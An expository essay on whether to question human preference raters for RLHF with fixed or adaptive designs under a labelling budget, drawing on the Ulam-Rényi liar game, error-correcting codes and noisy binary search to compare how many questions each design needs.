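# Adaptive or fixed questioning of human raters under a labelling budget: what the theory of searching with lies implies for collecting preferences on AI outputs

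## The choice between fixed and adaptive questioning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. A human rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better response. Developers buy anything from thousands to millions of these choices and use them to make the model's later responses more like the ones raters picked. Raters cost money and make mistakes, so a team with a budget for a given number of answers must choose whether to write all its questions in advance or use the early answers to decide what to ask later. Mathematicians study a simplified version of this choice as the Ulam-Rényi game, in which one player tries to find a hidden item by asking yes-or-no questions, and some of the answers may be lies.

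### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that during training the model generates several responses to a prompt and human reviewers then evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Developers mostly ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters often answer on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training.

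The choices are commonly used in one of two ways. The first is to train a reward model to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. This is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single score. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the main model without a separate reward model, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

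Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, show that both routes normally rest on the same assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a hidden score. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a rater chooses A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The log-odds of choosing A equal the score gap a − b. A gap of 0.85 means that about 70% of choices favour the better response. A gap of 3 raises this to 95%, and a gap of 0.1, a near tie, lowers it to about 52%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged because only the gap matters.

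The basic model also assumes that all raters share one set of scores. Liu and colleagues note that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values, so the 30% who choose the lower-scored response may have made a mistake or may want something different from a response. A rater's choice is wrong only relative to a target, such as the verdict of a careful reader or the taste of the intended users, and the developer has to pick that target.

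### Budget, rounds and the two designs

The budget is the total number of rater answers the team can buy. With 1,000 answers, it could collect one vote on each of 1,000 comparisons or five votes on each of 200.

Under fixed questioning, the team chooses every question, and how many raters will answer it, before seeing any answers. For example, *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a public dataset with exactly four votes on each of 10,461 comparisons, regardless of how obvious or doubtful each comparison turned out to be. Under adaptive questioning, later questions, or the number of votes on them, depend on earlier answers.

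A round is a group of questions that the team sends out together. Fixed questioning has one round, fully adaptive questioning has one round per answer, and other designs fall in between. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with simulated raters, compared three points on this range, using up to 200,000 choices in batches of 64. The "offline" method collected all the choices before any retraining. The "periodic" method retrained the model after every 400 batches (25,600 choices), for about eight rounds. The "online" method updated the model after every batch, for roughly 3,000 rounds.

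### What can adapt

The word "adaptive" refers to at least three different practices, and much of the disagreement among published results comes from treating them as one.

The simplest adaptive method is to vary the number of votes that each comparison gets. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, did this with ratings of single responses on a five-point scale. Three raters scored each response, and two more joined if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The average was 3.41 raters per response, which implies that about one response in five needed the extra pair. Using five raters for every response would have required almost 50% more ratings. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) sets out two more general rules, for labelling images. The first keeps buying labels for an item until confidence in the verdict passes a threshold, with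 a cap to limit spending on items that may never reach it. The second gives every item one label, then assigns each further label to the item whose verdict is currently least certain. The first rule suits a stream of new items or a collection too large for the budget, while the second needs the whole collection at the start.

A team can also adapt which of the existing responses it compares. In the most adaptive version of the DeepMind system, the model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and 100 small reward predictors estimated how a rater would choose between the responses in each pair. The system then sent out for rating the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" against "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", between which a rater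 could choose only by wording.

The choice of models that write the responses can also be fixed or adaptive. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed list of 17 models that were popular when annotation began in August 2024. An adaptive approach takes responses from the latest version of the model in training, so that raters judge the kind of text it now produces. Lambert considers this important for RLHF but acknowledges that the need for it "is not well documented".

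Two results from spring 2026 show how much it matters to separate the effect of adaptive selection from that of fresh responses. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method's performance at 200,000. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no gain in win rate from choosing pairs adaptively, which took about 20 times the computing time per cycle. But the systems Asghari and colleagues compared differed in three ways: the more efficient one used responses from the current model instead of the original, chose pairs adaptively, and was trained by a different method. Oh and colleagues varied only the selection and used responses from the current model on both sides, so their random baseline already had the benefit of fresh responses.

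That leaves part of the conflict unresolved, since the DeepMind team did see a further gain from selecting pairs. But the two studies used different selection rules. Oh and colleagues picked the prompts on which the model's output varied most, and then the pairs with the largest estimated gap in reward, which is close to the opposite of picking doubtful pairs. Neither study used live human raters; one got its labels from AI judges and the other from a simulator.

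### What the answers are for

A design's efficiency also depends on what the team wants. It may need the right verdict on one comparison, such as which of two replies to a medical question to use as the model answer in the rater guidelines. It may need right verdicts on a whole set, such as a test for reward models in which every item counts equally. Or it may want a good ranking or a good trained model, in which case individual verdicts matter only insofar as they improve that result.

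These goals call for different uses of the budget. Suppose that each answer is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the team can collect 1,000 answers. Five votes on each of 200 comparisons give a majority verdict that is right about 84% of the time, so about 167 verdicts are right and 33 are wrong. One vote on each of 1,000 comparisons gives about 700 right verdicts and 300 wrong ones. With that many errors, the larger set would make a poor test set, but it may well be better for training, because a reward model pools evidence across comparisons and some of the errors cancel.

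*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's AI chat characters, describes an experiment that supports this. Three raters judged each response pair. The team trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair with a single vote drawn at random. Tested on unanimous pairs, the models scored 70.9% and 71.0% respectively, against 66.8% for the untrained baseline. One vote per pair was therefore enough for training, and would have cost a third as much. It was too few for evaluation, because noise in the test labels hid most of the improvement. When the team tested on single votes, the measured gain from single-vote training fell from four points to about one.

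I would not apply that to every task, and neither would Nie and colleagues, who warn that engagement is subjective and that factual work may need stricter agreement.

The HelpSteer2 team reached a different conclusion for helpfulness ratings. Its early trials suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training, so it moved from one rater per response to at least three. The level of noise probably explains part of the difference. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of label noise to a standard collection of handwritten digits and trained classifiers under a fixed labelling budget. The noisier the labels, the more relabelling old examples helped compared with labelling new ones.

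### Random and systematic errors

The 84% in the example above depends on the errors being independent. A random error is a wrong answer that occurs independently of other answers to the same question, so repetition averages it out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten raters judged the same response pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Raters who were right 80% of the time, with an independent chance of error at each sitting, would agree with themselves exactly that often (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small and some raters may have changed their minds, but extra votes can correct random errors of this kind.

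A systematic error recurs across repetitions or raters because it has a common cause. The usual example is a preference for longer responses, since a padded answer that attracts one rater by its length will tend to attract the next. Lambert lists length and flattery among the known biases in preference data. In a majority-wrong comparison, where most raters in the pool would choose the worse response, more votes only make the wrong verdict look more reliable. Asking the same raters again does not expose the error either, because a rater with a steady bias answers consistently.

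### Why teams buy answers in fixed batches

The reasons for settling the questions in advance are mostly practical. Fixed questions let raters work in parallel. HelpSteer3-Preference has more than 40,000 comparisons with at least three answers each, from over 6,400 people. Collecting those answers one after another, at five minutes each, would take more than a year of round-the-clock work. Milder forms of adaptation lose much less time. The HelpSteer2 rule needs only two rounds, and thousands of responses can go through them at the same time.

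The schedule also makes it hard to adapt questions after each answer. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first weeks used for calibration. Vendors book raters for subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so a buyer who realises that the data would be more useful next month often cannot postpone collection. A team can revise its questions between deliveries fairly easily, but revising them after each answer would need software and a stand-by workforce that such a contract does not normally provide.

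Fixed samples are also easier to analyse. Liu and colleagues point out that adaptive collection makes the observations depend on one another, which uncertainty estimates must account for. Adaptive collection can also bias simple averages. Suppose each vote on a comparison has a 70% chance of favouring the better response, and a third vote is bought only when the first two disagree. Over many such comparisons, the average share of votes for the better response is about 73%, because the rule stops early when the first two votes agree. An analyst can correct for this if they know the stopping rule, but someone who receives only the finished dataset may not know there was one.

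Meta's schedule for its chat characters was a compromise between fixed and adaptive questioning. Nie and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which Meta deployed a model, gathered conversations and rater preferences, trained new reward models, trained the next chat model, and tested it before deploying again. The company went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Four of its preference batches are dated 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, so the rounds were between three and a half and six weeks apart. Meta kept the guidelines for raters nearly constant so that it could train on old and new batches together.

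The gaps between batches made the reward model less accurate on new choices. When trained on data up to September, it predicted only 57% of the October choices on saved conversations and 50%, no better than chance, of those that raters made while chatting live with a character. Adding the October batch to the training data raised those figures to 72% and 64%.

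## Counting the questions needed when some answers are wrong

The practical reasons for collecting answers in fixed batches would matter less if adaptive questioning needed far fewer answers. Mathematicians have worked out the difference in the number of answers needed for the Ulam-Rényi game, in which a questioner has q questions to identify one of n objects and the responder may lie up to k times. In his 1976 autobiography, Stanisław Ulam asked how many questions it would take to find a whole number between one and a million if the responder could lie once or twice. Alfréd Rényi had described a similar game in 1961.

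The questioner may ask general questions of the form "Is the number in this set?", for any set. People who rate AI responses could not answer most such questions, but the game shows the best each design could do if questions could take any form.

A strategy wins only if it identifies the object no matter which object the responder picks or which answers are lies. A misread question counts toward the k wrong answers just as a deliberate falsehood does.

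### Lists of questions as codes

Suppose the questioner writes all q questions in advance. Each object then has a codeword, the string of q ones and zeros that records its truthful answers, with 1 for yes. The responder's actual answers differ from the codeword in at most k places. The questioner can always identify the right object if every two codewords differ in at least 2k + 1 places, because no string of answers can then be within k changes of both. If two codewords are closer than that, some string of answers fits both objects and the questioner has to guess.

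This is also the definition of a code that corrects k errors, which engineers use to send data over noisy lines. The simplest example is asking one question three times. The codewords are 111 and 000, which differ in three places, so the majority answer is still correct if one answer is a lie.

Under adaptive questioning an object has no single codeword, because the later questions depend on the earlier answers. Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang (2022) explain the equivalent coding problem in *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback*. Alice sends Bob a message one bit at a time over a line that sometimes flips bits. After each bit, Bob tells her, without error, what he has received, and she uses this to choose her next bit. Bob corresponds to the questioner, because his feedback amounts to a question about the message, and Alice's next bit is the answer. Any result about codes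 with feedback, which Elwyn Berlekamp introduced in his 1964 thesis, is therefore also a result about adaptive questioning.

### The counting bound

A simple count gives a limit on what any strategy can do. For a given strategy, the object and the pattern of lies (say, lies in the third and eleventh answers) determine every answer in the game. The strategy specifies the first question, the object and the lie pattern determine its answer, that answer determines the second question, and so on. Two different lie patterns for the same object always produce different sequences of answers, because at the first place where the patterns differ, the question is the same and the answers are opposite.

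The number of ways to choose i places out of q is C(q,i). Each object can therefore produce C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k) different sequences of answers. The questioner must be able to tell the objects apart, so no two objects can share a sequence. Only 2^q sequences exist, which gives

n × [C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k)] ≤ 2^q

The argument holds whether or not the questions adapt, so neither design can beat this bound. When q is large compared with k, the bound says that q must be at least about

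log₂ n + k log₂ q − log₂ k!

The first term is the number of questions needed to find the object when every answer is true. The other two terms are the extra questions needed to work out which answers were lies.

### One lie among a million numbers

Without lies, 20 questions are enough to find a number up to a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. If one answer may be a lie, q questions can be enough to find one of n numbers only if n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q. For a million numbers, 24 questions are too few, because 25 million is more than 2^24, or about 16.8 million. Twenty-five questions satisfy the inequality, because 26 million is less than 2^25, or about 33.6 million.

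Repetition alone takes many more questions than this. Asking for each of the number's 20 binary digits three times takes 60 questions. Asking for each digit twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree, takes up to 41.

*A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives an adaptive strategy that needs only 25 questions. The questioner first asks for each of the 20 binary digits once. One number then fits all the answers, and up to 20 others fit all but one, since the lie may have been about any digit. The questioner uses the remaining five questions to choose among these up to 21 candidates.

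The leader, the number that fits all the answers so far, is the hardest to confirm, because if it is right, the responder can still lie once. Six of the 32 possible sequences for the next five answers could then occur, one with no lie and five with one lie. If any of the other 20 candidates is right, the responder has already lied, so only one sequence could occur. The total across all candidates is 26, which fits within 32.

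- Question 21 asks whether the number is in a set made up of the leader and 11 of the other candidates. If the answer is no, the 11 drop out, since each would now need two lies. The leader and the nine candidates outside the set remain. The responder has no lie left under any of these ten, so four ordinary halving questions finish the job.
- If the answer is yes, the leader and 11 others remain. Question 22 asks about the leader and four of them. A no leaves eight candidates, no lies and three questions.
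- After another yes, question 23 asks about the leader and one of the remaining four. A no leaves four candidates and two questions.
- After a third yes, question 24 asks about the leader alone. A yes settles the matter, and a no leaves two candidates for question 25.

A fixed list can do equally well. *Ulam's Game and Error Correcting Codes* (Krieger, 2012) describes one that Ivan Niven published in 1988, based on the Hamming code, a standard code for correcting one error. The questions are numbered from 1 to 25. Questions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are checks, and the other 20 ask for one binary digit each. Each check covers the digit questions whose numbers include the check's number when written as sums of distinct powers of two. Check 1 therefore covers the odd-numbered questions from 3 to 25, and check 8 covers questions 9 to 15, 24 and 25. Each check asks whether the digits it covers contain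 an odd number of ones.

After the last answer, the questioner recalculates the five checks from the 20 digits and compares them with the responder's answers. If they all agree, the responder told the truth throughout. If any fail, the numbers of the failed checks add up to the number of the question on which the responder lied. A lie on question 13, for example, makes checks 8, 4 and 1 fail, and 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. A lie on a check makes only that check fail.

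So allowing for one lie requires five extra questions under either design. Krieger adds that Niven's method matches the best adaptive strategy when n is a power of two, and needs at most one more question than that strategy for any other n.

### Two or more lies

With two lies, each object can produce 1 + q + q(q − 1)/2 sequences of answers. For 28 questions this is 407, so a million objects would need 407 million sequences, which is more than 2^28, or about 268 million. For 29 questions it is 436, and 436 million is less than 2^29, or about 537 million. At least 29 questions are therefore needed, and *Solution of Ulam's problem on binary search with two lies* (1988) proves that an adaptive questioner can always find the object with 29.

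After the same 20 digit questions, one number fits the answers with no lies, up to 20 fit with one lie, and up to 190 fit with two. Nine more questions allow 512 sequences of answers. The number that fits with no lies can produce 46 of them, each number that fits with one lie can produce ten, and each that fits with two can produce one. The total is at most 46 + 200 + 190 = 436. The questioner can write all nine questions at once and still ensure that no two numbers can produce the same sequence, so 29 questions in two rounds are enough.

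We can build a fixed list of questions from BCH codes, which extend the Hamming code to several errors. According to lecture notes from UC San Diego, the versions that correct two errors have 2^m − 1 positions, of which 2m are checks. Taking m = 5 gives 31 positions, with 21 digits for the number and ten checks. A million numbers need only 20 digits, so the questioner can drop one and ask 30 questions. The best adaptive strategy therefore saves at most one question.

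With three lies, the counting bound rises to 33 questions and the gap widens. According to Han's *BCH Codes*, a code with 2^m − 1 positions needs at most mt checks to correct t errors. The 31-position code no longer has room for 20 digits, so the questioner must use the 63-position code, and its 18 checks bring the fixed list to 38 questions. Other codes may give a shorter list.

| Lies allowed | Fewest questions the bound permits | Fixed list from a Hamming or BCH code | Fixed list that repeats each digit question |
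|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 60 |
| 2 | 29 | 30 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 38 | 140 |

Comparing Han's formula with the counting bound shows how large the gap can become. For k lies and a large number of objects, a BCH list exceeds the bound by at most about k + log₂ k! questions. This limit is three questions for two lies and fewer than six for three, and it does not grow with the number of objects. The excess in the last column is much larger, although the questions in both that column and the one before it are fixed. Most of the saving from a better design here comes from questions that combine several digits, and the questioner can write those in advance.

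### When the number of lies grows with the number of questions

A limit of two or three lies is unrealistic for a long questionnaire, since people who answer more questions make more mistakes. The alternative is to allow lies in up to a fraction r of the answers. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found that the questioner's prospects change abruptly at particular values of r. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, restate the theorem and give the number of questions needed in each case.

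| Rules | Limit on the share of lies | At the limit itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 1/4 | The questioner can win, but the number of questions grows in proportion to n |
| Adaptive questions, with a limit on the total number of lies | 1/3 | The responder wins if there are five or more objects |
| Adaptive questions, with a limit that also holds after every answer | 1/2 | The responder wins if there are three or more objects |

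Below each limit, the questioner can win with a number of questions proportional to log n. Above it, if there are enough objects, the responder can keep the questioner from identifying the right one with certainty, no matter how many questions the questioner asks.

These limits apply when lies fall where they do the most damage. Random errors are much easier to handle. Suppose a questioner asks for each of 20 binary digits 101 times, 2,020 questions in all, and each answer has an independent 30% chance of being wrong. Taking the majority answer for each digit gives the right number more than 99% of the time, even though 30% is above the limit for a fixed list. But a responder who chooses where to lie can defeat the same list by lying 51 times about one digit, which is 2.5% of the answers. For raters, the limits are therefore most relevant when errors are concentrated on the same questions.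 A pool with a 30% random error rate can still be useful under a fixed design.

### Why fixed lists stop at one quarter

The limit for fixed lists follows from the Plotkin bound on codewords. If the true answer to a question is yes for a of the M objects, the question separates a(M − a) pairs, which is at most M²/4. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs in total, so on average a pair of codewords differs in at most a fraction M/(2(M − 1)) of the places. This fraction approaches one half as M grows.

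Some pair must therefore differ in about half the places or fewer. The responder picks such a pair and answers truthfully wherever the two objects agree. Where they differ, half of the responder's answers fit one object and half fit the other. At most about a quarter of all the answers are then lies, whichever object is the real one, and the questioner cannot tell which of the two is real.

If the fraction of wrong answers is below one quarter, a long enough list of randomly chosen sets will work. Two random codewords differ in close to half their places, and the chance that a given pair differs in far fewer falls exponentially with the length of the list, so a length proportional to log n is enough to keep every pair far enough apart.

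The formula also shows that adaptivity gives no extra tolerance for lies when there are four or fewer objects. With two objects, the codewords can differ in every place, so a fixed list can handle any share of lies below one half. With three or four, the codewords can differ from each other in two thirds of their places (000, 011, 101 and 110, repeated as often as needed), which gives a limit of one third, the same as for adaptive questioning. The fixed limit drops to 0.3 with five or six objects and approaches one quarter as the number of objects grows. A single comparison between two AI responses has only two possible verdicts, so adaptivity gives no extra tolerance there.

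### Why adaptive questions stop at one third

An adaptive questioner can notice which two objects are hard to tell apart and ask questions that separate them. This defeats a responder whose tactic is to give answers that fall halfway between two codewords. *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta and Zhang, 2024) describes a tactic that still works against adaptive questions, using a version of an argument that goes back to Berlekamp.

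The responder tracks three objects that could be the target. Each question splits them three to none or two to one, and the responder gives the answer that is true for the majority, so each answer counts as a lie against at most one object. Once the object with the second-fewest lies against it has reached q/3 lies, the responder always gives the answer that is true for that object.

Suppose a game has 30 questions and the responder may lie up to ten times. An object's count is the number of answers that must be lies if that object is the right one. After 24 answers, the three objects have counts of 4, 10 and 10. If the responder answers the last six questions as if the second object were the right one, its count stays at ten. The first object's count can rise by at most six, so it can't exceed ten either. Both objects are therefore still possible at the end.

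The result is the same whenever the switch comes. If it comes after T answers, the three counts add up to at most T and two of them are at least q/3, so the smallest is at most T − 2q/3. Even if the smallest count goes up by one with each of the remaining q − T answers, it ends no higher than q/3.

### The Spencer-Winkler strategy

Spencer and Winkler's strategy lets the questioner get as close to one third as desired. Gupta and Zhang describe it as a game with coins on a numbered line. Each object has a coin, and the coin's position is the number of lies the responder must have told if that object is the right one. All the coins start at zero. For each question:

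1. The questioner ranks the coins from the lowest position to the highest, breaking ties in any way.
2. The questioner asks whether the object is one of those with an odd rank.
3. If the answer is yes, every coin with an even rank moves up by one. If the answer is no, every coin with an odd rank moves up by one.
4. Any coin that has passed the permitted number of lies leaves the game, and the questioner ranks the rest again.

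With eight objects, the first answer conflicts with four of them and leaves the other four with no conflicts. After the second answer, two objects have no conflicts, four have one and two have two. After the third, one object has none, three have one, three have two and one has three, whatever the responder has said. In this phase the strategy works like ordinary halving, except that it keeps the objects that conflict with some answers and counts each object's conflicts.

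The proof that it works tracks the three lowest coins. The sum of their positions rises by roughly one per question, except in the opening phase, when many coins are tied at zero. That phase takes about log₂ n questions, so it matters little in a long game. As Gupta and colleagues explain, Spencer and Winkler show that before the third-lowest coin leaves, the responder can do no better than answer "even" every time, so the proof has to cover only that sequence of answers.

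If the total for three coins keeps rising at that rate, they cannot all stay below q/3 until the end, so the third has to leave. The last two coins always rank first and second, so each question separates them and each answer moves exactly one of them. Their combined total therefore rises by one per question, and the second coin also reaches about q/3 by the end. If the permitted share of lies is slightly below one third, only the right object remains.

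### A limit that holds at every stage

The 1/2 in the third row of the table comes from requiring the share of lies to stay within the limit after every answer, so the responder cannot use the whole game's allowance of lies early. If the limit is 40%, for example, the responder must answer the first two questions truthfully, and can have lied at most twice after five answers and at most four times after ten.

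Dhagat and colleagues describe Aslam and Dhagat's simple way to use this restriction. The questioner splits the remaining candidates in half and repeats the same question until one half could contain the target only if too many answers were lies. Each split can multiply the total number of questions so far by about 1/(1 − r), because the evidence against a candidate has to outweigh all the earlier answers that fitted it. When r is 40%, the total grows roughly as n to the power 0.74. Spencer and Winkler's strategy, which uses general questions, needs only a number of questions proportional to log n.

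This higher limit would be a poor guide for most rating projects. A pool that is wrong 20% of the time over a whole contract may be wrong more than half the time in its first week, while raters are learning the guidelines. Such a pool stays within the overall limit for adaptive questioning but breaks the higher limit, which must hold throughout.

### How few rounds are enough

Full adaptivity is rarely practical with human raters, but Dumitriu and Spencer (2005) proved in *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel* that, when the number of lies is fixed, two rounds of questions can search asymptotically as many objects. For q yes-or-no questions and at most k lies, the maximum in both cases is about 2^q / C(q,k), which matches the counting bound when q is large. The theorem also covers responders who can lie in only one direction.

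The first round contains nearly all the questions, and the second contains about k log₂ q. In the million-number example, the first round has 20 questions and the second has five for one lie or nine for two. The second round can be small because the first leaves a short list of candidates, roughly as many as there are ways to place the lies, and finding the right one takes few questions, even with some protection against further lies. *Two-batch liar games on a general bounded channel* (2009) extended the analysis to a range of sizes for the second round.

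Dumitriu and Spencer left open whether a single round of questions can also match fully adaptive questioning asymptotically, though they mildly expected that it could. For a fixed number of lies, the BCH lists already need only a few more questions than fully adaptive questioning, so the answer matters more to coding theory than to a labelling budget.

Two rounds achieve less when the lies are limited to a share of the answers, because the responder can then concentrate many of them in one round. Gupta and colleagues prove that for any chosen margin below one third, a constant number of rounds is enough. That number depends on the margin but not on the number of objects. The number of questions remains proportional to log n.

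The method divides the questioning into stages. In some stages, the questioner uses an ordinary fixed code on all the objects at once, which moves most of them towards elimination but may move a few too slowly. When a small group is well separated from the rest, the next stage uses questions designed to distinguish between its members. Once only two objects remain, the questioner asks only about features on which they differ. For a margin of ε, the method uses about 1/ε stages, each with several rounds, so getting within one percentage point of one third would take around 100 stages. The theorem therefore falls far short of showing that two or three rounds would be enough.

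The same paper shows that the number of rounds must grow, because any fixed number has a ceiling strictly below one third. Suppose there are two rounds. If the first contains less than a twelfth of the questions, the responder answers no to all of them, which tells the questioner nothing, and then plays the second round as a fixed list. If the first round is longer, the responder can keep three objects alive by lying in no more than about 30% of its answers, then use the majority tactic for the rest. The proof shows that the two-round ceiling is at most about 0.331, and it may be lower.

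With general questions, the main advantage of adaptive questioning is therefore that it tolerates more lies. It saves few questions while lies are rare, and the saving becomes large only as the share of lies approaches the point where fixed lists fail. Suppose the responder may lie in a quarter of the answers. Dhagat and colleagues describe an adaptive strategy that repeatedly halves a block of numbers and backs up a step when the answers contradict each other. It finds a number among a million within 164 questions. A fixed list would need a number of questions proportional to the million possibilities, and no fixed list would work if the share of lies rose slightly above a quarter.

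## Choosing a question format that raters can answer

Fixed lists built from codes rely on general questions, most of which raters cannot answer. Raters can say which of two responses is better, or whether a response has a particular attribute. When questions are limited to these kinds, a fixed list can need more than a hundred times as many questions as adaptive questioning, instead of only one or two more.

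### Why raters cannot answer a code's questions

Suppose a team wants to record ten yes-or-no attributes of a response, such as whether it answers the question, names a source or contains a factual error. Ten attributes allow 1,024 combinations. If at most one answer is a lie, a Hamming code can find the right combination with 14 fixed questions, the fewest that the counting bound permits. Ten of these ask about one attribute each. The other four are checks, each of which lists six of the attributes and asks whether an odd number of them are present. A check on only two attributes would ask, "Is exactly one of these true?"

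To answer a check, a rater has to judge all six attributes and count them, and a single mistake reverses the answer. A rater who misjudges each attribute 10% of the time, independently, gets the check right only about 63% of the time. At a 20% error rate, that falls to about 52%, barely better than guessing. The checks don't save any work either. The whole list takes 34 judgements, 10 for the single attributes and 24 for the checks, whereas asking about every attribute three times takes 30.

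Dhagat and colleagues note that combined questions of this kind make efficient fixed lists possible. *Binary Classification with XOR Queries* (2020) describes a trial of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, using 600 photographs of cats and dogs. Workers answered some questions about single images and some that combined four images, at one cent each. Given the error rates in the data, the theoretical minimum for labelling all the images was 2,300 answers with combined questions and 5,200 with single ones. In practice, the combined questions did better than the single ones under two methods of analysis but only matched them under a third, so the trial did not clearly show the expected saving. Checking six claims about a long answer is much harder than recognising four animals, so I expect less from combined questions about AI responses.

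Codes are more useful when the answer is one of several categories that fall into natural groups. Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2013), in *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory*, use them to design easy yes-or-no questions for crowd workers, and their simulations and Mechanical Turk data suggest that good codes may do better than majority voting. *Sequential Multi-Class Labeling in Crowdsourcing* (2017) takes a similar approach, partly because workers often lack the expertise to choose reliably among many categories. A team could try this to sort faulty responses by type of fault. Codes are less suited to positions on a quality scale, which don't form such groups. For example, the last binary digit of position 613 shows only that the number is odd, and raters can't judge that from a response.

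### Placing a response on a scale

Suppose a team has 999 reference responses, ranked from worst to best. A new response belongs in one of 1,000 positions: below them all, between two neighbours, or above them all. A rater can compare the new response with any reference.

Dhagat and colleagues prove that a fixed list of comparison questions needs at least (n − 1)(2k + 1) questions to guarantee finding the correct position among n when up to k answers are lies. For 1,000 positions and one lie, that is 999 × 3 = 2,997 questions.

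This many questions is enough, because the questioner can use each reference 2k + 1 times and take the majority answer. With fewer questions, the list must use some reference at most 2k times. The two positions on either side of that reference have the same true answers for every other reference, so the responder can answer those questions truthfully and split the remaining answers as evenly as possible between "better" and "worse". At most k answers are then lies, whichever position is the real one, so the questioner cannot tell which it is.

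For any two neighbouring positions, only one of the 999 references separates them, whereas about half the questions in a good code separate any two objects. A fixed list has to protect the answers about every reference against lies, because nobody knows in advance which reference will matter.

An adaptive questioner can find the right position among 1,000 with ten questions that each halve the remaining positions, if every answer is true. If the responder can lie once, the questioner can ask each question twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree. Only one question can produce a disagreement, so this takes at most 21 answers.

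Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, do better still. Their strategy, which they published in full in 1980, needs at most

log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n + O(k log k)

comparison questions, where the last term stands for a quantity that grows no faster than k log k. No strategy can improve on the first two terms, even with general questions. Their more exact result puts the answer for 1,000 positions and one lie at 14 or 15. Long (1992), in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle*, later showed that the same algorithm needs only a number of questions proportional to log n + k, a tighter limit when there are many lies.

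In this strategy, the questioner weights each position by the number of answer sequences that would still be possible if it were the true one, as in the million-number example. The questioner then chooses the dividing point so that either answer would leave the same total weight, which is always possible on a continuous scale.

For example, suppose there are 14 questions and the first answer puts the response in the lower half. Ordinary halving would divide next at position 250, but the balanced point is near 271. An answer of "below" would rule out the upper half, because a response there would mean both answers were lies. An answer of "above" would leave the whole upper half possible, because the first answer could be the lie, so the dividing point should leave fewer lower-half positions above it than below it. At the end, the remaining positions may lie in several separate stretches of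 the scale. Narrowing these to one can take up to k extra comparisons, which is why the result for one lie is 14 or 15 questions.

### Questions about single attributes

Asking about separate attributes considerably narrows the gap between fixed and adaptive questioning. Dhagat and colleagues show that for m independent attributes and up to k lies, a fixed list needs m(2k + 1) questions and an adaptive strategy needs m(k + 1) + k. With ten attributes and at most one lie, the fixed list needs 30 questions and the adaptive strategy needs 21.

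The adaptive questioner asks about each attribute until one answer has come up k + 1 times. Every minority answer is a lie, so there can be at most k of them across all the attributes. A fixed list has to allow for k lies about each attribute, even though there can be only k in total.

Any adaptive strategy needs at least m(k + 1) + k of these questions in the worst case. The responder can say no to everything until one more no would settle the last doubtful attribute. If the budget is smaller than m(k + 1) + k, at most k questions remain at that point, and the responder can answer yes to any that concern that attribute. The questioner then has at most k yeses and k noes about it, which is too few to settle it.

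| Question format (one lie) | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, 1,000 positions or ten attributes | 14 | 14 |
| Ten single attributes | 30 | 21 |
| Comparisons on a scale of 1,000 positions | 2,997 | 14 or 15 |

Comparisons are thus the worst format here for a fixed list of questions, but almost as good as general questions when each question can depend on earlier answers. A team that has to write all its questions in advance might do better with a checklist than with a finely graded scale, if the attributes capture what it cares about. But a checklist doesn't rank answers by itself, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether an accurate but rude answer is better than a polite one with a small error.

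The contrast also appears when the responder may lie in up to a fixed share of the answers. If up to 10% of answers may be lies, a fixed list of 20 or more comparison questions cannot guarantee the right result with more than six positions. The corresponding maximum for questions about single attributes is five positions when the questions are fixed and nine when they adapt. Adaptive comparisons have no such maximum as long as the share of lies is below one third, the same threshold as for general questions. For 1,000 positions and up to 10% lies, Dhagat and colleagues' formula gives 163 questions, although a better strategy may need fewer.

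### Random errors and near ties

Even when errors are random, a fixed list of comparisons needs a number of questions proportional to n to find the exact position reliably. Only one reference separates two neighbouring positions, so the list needs answers about nearly every reference. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) prove in *Computing with Noisy Information* that an adaptive search needs only a number of questions proportional to log(n/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong final result. They assume that errors are independent and that every answer is right with at least some fixed probability above one half.

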